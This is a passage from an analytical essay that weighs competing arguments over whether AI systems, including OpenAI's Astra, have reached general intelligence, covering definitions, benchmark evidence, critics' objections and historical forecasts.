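| Human breadth | Perform most cognitive tasks as well as people | Only as much as those tasks require |
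| Economic value | Outperform people at most valuable work | Only as much as the work requires |

A company could conceivably meet the economic definition by retraining a system for each occupation and again whenever the work changed. Its engineers would then do much of the adapting. Chollet would not count the result as general intelligence, even if it transformed the economy.

### Chen and colleagues' case that AGI is here

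Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature in 2026 that language models already have human-level intelligence. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, their university, they defined it as having breadth, or ability in several areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, or performing well in those areas.

They then removed requirements that people do not meet either. No individual knows everything or can do every cognitive task, and no one can control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. People have false memories, so a model that sometimes invents facts could still be intelligent. They also argued that a body is not essential, because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

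They proposed three levels of positive evidence. The first is adequate conversation, and people in a 2025 study judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which is beyond almost everyone. They held that the best models had reached the first two levels, and concluded that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

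The comparison with individuals is hard to dismiss, because anyone who says that a model's mistakes rule out general intelligence has to explain why people's mistakes do not. The argument is less convincing about learning. Chen and colleagues reject the demand that a model learn instantly, because no one expects that of a person. But people do learn a new job over weeks and remember it, whereas a model with fixed weights can lose what it has worked out when its harness deletes the notes.

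Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people from those without, and could then sort photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people became less confident or withheld judgement, while the models tended to stay confident.

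The news study points to a difference that matters in a changing environment, where a system has to notice that its usual assumptions may no longer hold. The critics' economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but the gain depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. They also wrote before Astra. Their objection that benchmarks reveal little about novelty applies less to ARC-AGI-3, whose test games were unpublished.

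A third position rests on how the models work. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour without assuming any intelligence, and that establishing AGI would require behaviour this mechanism cannot fully account for. No fully understood machine could meet that standard, because its mechanism would explain everything it does. Knowing that a model produces text piece by piece also does not explain why its next move in an unfamiliar game is a good one.

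### The claims about Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era at the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026. Huxiu reports that a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, and that he answered that AGI no longer had a role in the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more a matter of mission and spirit. In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" three days after the launch.

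The AGI Society, which supports research on general intelligence, checked these claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that neither man had specified a definition or test. Brockman did indicate what he considered important, though. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, he acknowledged in the interview that definitions differ, and emphasised how a system behaves and whether it can learn and adapt.

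The best evidence for Brockman's view is that Astra did well on new games, research-level mathematics and computer work. That range is much closer to general competence than Deep Blue's mastery of one game. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since Turing. The results below show how uneven the coverage was:

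| Proposed test | Evidence about Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | ARC Prize tested it, with scores that depended on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | OpenAI reported 97.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, with tools) | 57.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam (office tasks) | OpenAI reported 59.3% |
| AutomationBench (multi-step workflows) | OpenAI reported 41.4% |
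| Turing's imitation game | Only results from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test (creating something the designers cannot account for) | Only results from earlier GPT models |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Marcus knew of no success by any AI at the launch |

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up the last test for a bet in 2024. They agreed that success on eight of its ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. One task is to master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Others are to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, write a Pulitzer-calibre book and make a Nobel-calibre discovery.

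Commenting on Astra's launch, Marcus said it would be good to see whether the model could make progress on any of the ten tasks (his remarks are reproduced in a forum discussion, *On Progress Toward AGI*). Some of Astra's known results are relevant to these tasks. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video-game task but uses small puzzles instead of full games. OpenAI said it had used Astra to put a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, into a form that a computer can check. A single example does not establish that Astra could do this for arbitrary proofs.

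A different, more capable OpenAI model had produced the proposed proof. The AGI Society warned against crediting Astra with it, because abilities spread across several systems do not make any one of them general.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticised the ten tasks as too hard, arguing that several require superintelligence. It is right about the Nobel-calibre discovery, which almost no one could make. Forrester classified Astra as an early form of AGI because it could learn, collaborate and build tools. According to Diario TI, Forrester also accepted that Astra's learning lasted only a session, that its collaboration was unreliable and that it needed close supervision. The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet support the claim of AGI.

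Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published on 8 October, reported warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation. That explanation does not fit ARC-AGI-3 well, because neither harness told Astra how to play the games. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but leaves out many other aspects of intelligence. He added that there will probably never be a single test of something general.

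Brockman, Marcus and Chollet could agree on every result and still disagree about whether Astra is an AGI, because they define the term differently. Their disagreement therefore does not prove that AGI has not arrived. Huxiu argued that it does, since a real arrival would end the dispute.

### Speed of adaptation as a replacement

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue against using AGI as the goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The group, which includes the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that human intelligence is not general. For example, Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human chess player in history, yet ordinary computers easily beat him. In their view, people seem general only because they judge themselves on tasks that evolution prepared them for.

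They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning that a system can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do and can learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They argue that a list of tasks would keep growing, whereas anyone can time how long a system takes to learn.

Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis was describing what a brain could learn without those limits.

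Their case for specialised systems draws on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem gives equal weight to problems with no pattern, such as predicting fair coin tosses. The problems people care about usually have patterns in common, so a broad system can still be useful. Broad training helped robots deal with unfamiliar objects, although a specialist may still do better at a single task such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

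Learning speed is also not simple to measure, because the result depends on what the system already knows and which tasks are chosen. A model that has read thousands of books on chess will learn a chess variant faster than one that has not, so Chollet's measure takes prior knowledge into account. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the goal to useful tasks but do not define "useful", so much of the old disagreement about what to include would come back.

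### Gigerenzer's stable-world principle

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer explains where AI succeeds with his stable-world principle, which holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. He counts chess and Go among stable situations. He argues that under uncertainty, people using simple rules of thumb can do as well or better.

One of Gigerenzer's main examples is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from people's web searches. It missed the out-of-season swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google's engineers revised it, but it then overestimated flu for much of 2011 to 2013. Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that a far simpler method would have been more accurate: using the most recent count of flu-related visits to doctors as the forecast. Because this method used only the latest count, it avoided relying on older data, which in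 the case of web searches had become misleading.

The principle fits the failure of trained Atari-playing systems when an opponent's paddle stopped moving. It also fits Astra's success with unfamiliar games, because each game's rules stayed fixed while Astra learned them. City traffic is harder to reconcile with the principle, because Waymo's cars share the streets with people who behave unpredictably, yet have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would. Gigerenzer could reply that traffic is stable overall, even if individual drivers are not, and that companies restrict where the cars go.

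That reply is reasonable, but if every environment that AI masters is afterwards counted as stable, no result could contradict the principle. Testing the principle would require rating the stability of several environments before AI systems try them, then comparing the ratings with the results.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible. They say open-ended environments are complex and non-ergodic, so even a very long record of the past may not represent what can happen next. They conclude that no one can build the models a machine would need to behave intelligently in such environments. They reject rising benchmark scores as counterevidence, citing contaminated training data and badly constructed tests.

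Landgrebe and Smith are right that past data cannot guarantee success in a changing, open-ended environment. But people cannot predict such an environment reliably either, and they often cope by watching what happens and correcting their mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that people are complex systems of a kind no computer model can capture. Even if they are right, that does not mean a machine must copy people to cope. Brooks's robots moved around busy offices with no overall model of them. To rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no approximate model, combined with constant correction, could ever be good enough.

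### Did adaptation in the 1950s settle anything?

Sceptics sometimes argue that adaptation proves little about generality, because Ashby's homeostat and Samuel's checkers program both adapted and neither had general intelligence. Both premises are true, and they do establish that a machine can adapt without being general.

Applying this to modern systems also assumes that they adapt in the same limited way. Astra is the best counterexample. It had to discover each game's controls, rules and goal for itself, whereas Ashby had wired in the homeostat's possible settings and Samuel had supplied his program's features and rules.

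The argument also fails if it treats adaptation as irrelevant. On Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent that could adapt to enough different environments would be generally intelligent. Calling a machine "adaptive" is therefore not very informative, and the evidence for general intelligence is the range of changes the machine can handle. Astra's range is far wider than the homeostat's, but its best-documented adaptation was in one format of small, closed games.

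### From a narrow past to a narrow future

A second argument is that the latest success in AI will stay narrow because every earlier famous success did. Deep Blue could not play checkers, for example, and AlphaGo could not drive a car.

In *From So Simple a Beginning* (2022), Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, considered AGI unlikely "any time soon". He pointed to IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. Watson answered questions on so many subjects that it seemed ready for other work, but when IBM adapted it for medicine, it produced a set of assistants for routine tasks. Shadbolt expected AI to keep filling specialist niches. He also named three obstacles, and there has since been more progress on some than on others.

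The first was transferring ability from one task to another, and this is where later developments have most clearly contradicted Shadbolt. By 2026 a single language model could write software, solve research-level mathematics and play games it had not seen. Shadbolt had noticed that GPT-3 could be adapted to many tasks, but he did not expect such models to become general soon.

He was more accurate about distribution shift, which occurs when a system meets conditions that differ from those in its training data. Command-line agents in 2026 still performed much worse after unannounced changes, and defences against one trick in Go failed against new versions of it.

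Shadbolt called the lack of grounding in the world the largest obstacle. Robots have since learned to tidy rooms they have never seen, but they still fail at most long household tasks. Language models act mainly through computers.

Shadbolt also wrote that for the foreseeable future no AI would have a reasonable claim to enough of the attributes of general intelligence. Four years later, Chen and colleagues claimed in Nature that AI did have enough of them. Whether their claim is reasonable is still disputed, and because Shadbolt gave neither a date nor a precise definition, nobody can judge his forecast simply right or wrong. He added that he saw no objection in principle to machines with general intelligence.

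The argument from past narrowness also has a statistical problem, because it assumes that the next system will be like the earlier ones. Laplace's rule of succession makes the same assumption. It says that if all n cases have turned out the same way, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten narrow successes would give an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, that the next will be narrow. But Deep Blue's engineers built it for chess, whereas language models learn from text on almost every subject, so the old successes are a poor guide to how widely the new systems' skills will carry over.

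These cases are still a good reason to test for transfer instead of assuming it. People thought Watson's broad knowledge would make it useful in medicine, and they were largely wrong. Likewise, a language model's success in mathematics does not show that it can run a shop.

### Will the remaining barriers fall?

Optimists draw the opposite conclusion from the same history, arguing that because every named barrier has been overcome, the rest will be too. A program beat Dreyfus at chess in 1967, another beat a top professional at Go in 2016, and by 2025 people often mistook a language model for a person. Julian Togelius and his colleagues had expected language models to fail at new games, and even ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people.

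The first premise is false as it stands, because such lists leave out the barriers that remain. The coffee test requires a machine to go into a stranger's home and make coffee, finding and using equipment it has never seen. No AI was known to have completed any Marcus–Brundage task when Astra appeared. The robots in *PAIR* completed none of their 120 attempts at long household tasks.

The lists also omit the optimists' own failed predictions, so they don't show that machines can take decades longer than predicted to overcome a barrier. According to Scientific American, Marvin Minsky expected in 1970 that machines would soon be able to appreciate literature, service a car and cope with office rivalries. More than half a century later, no single machine can do all of that.

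When a machine succeeds at a task thought to require intelligence, critics often decide that the task never required it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, now known as the AI effect. Optimists see this as changing the standard after a machine has met it. Chollet thought the critics often had a point. They had assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well because a person does, and Deep Blue proved that assumption wrong by playing well without it.

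The record does give good grounds to predict, more narrowly, that a test is unlikely to stay out of reach of AI systems permanently if it runs on a computer, has clear scoring and allows developers to try again and again. The tests that AI systems mastered fastest usually had these features. ARC-AGI-3 had all three, and the best score rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months.

Marcus and Brundage named all ten tasks in their bet in advance and set a deadline of the end of 2027, so neither side can choose the tasks after seeing which ones AI systems have completed. Of the ten, converting proofs into a checkable form is the best suited to automatic checking, because a computer can verify each result. Writing a Pulitzer-calibre book is much less suited to it, since judges may disagree and a developer cannot get thousands of reliable verdicts overnight.
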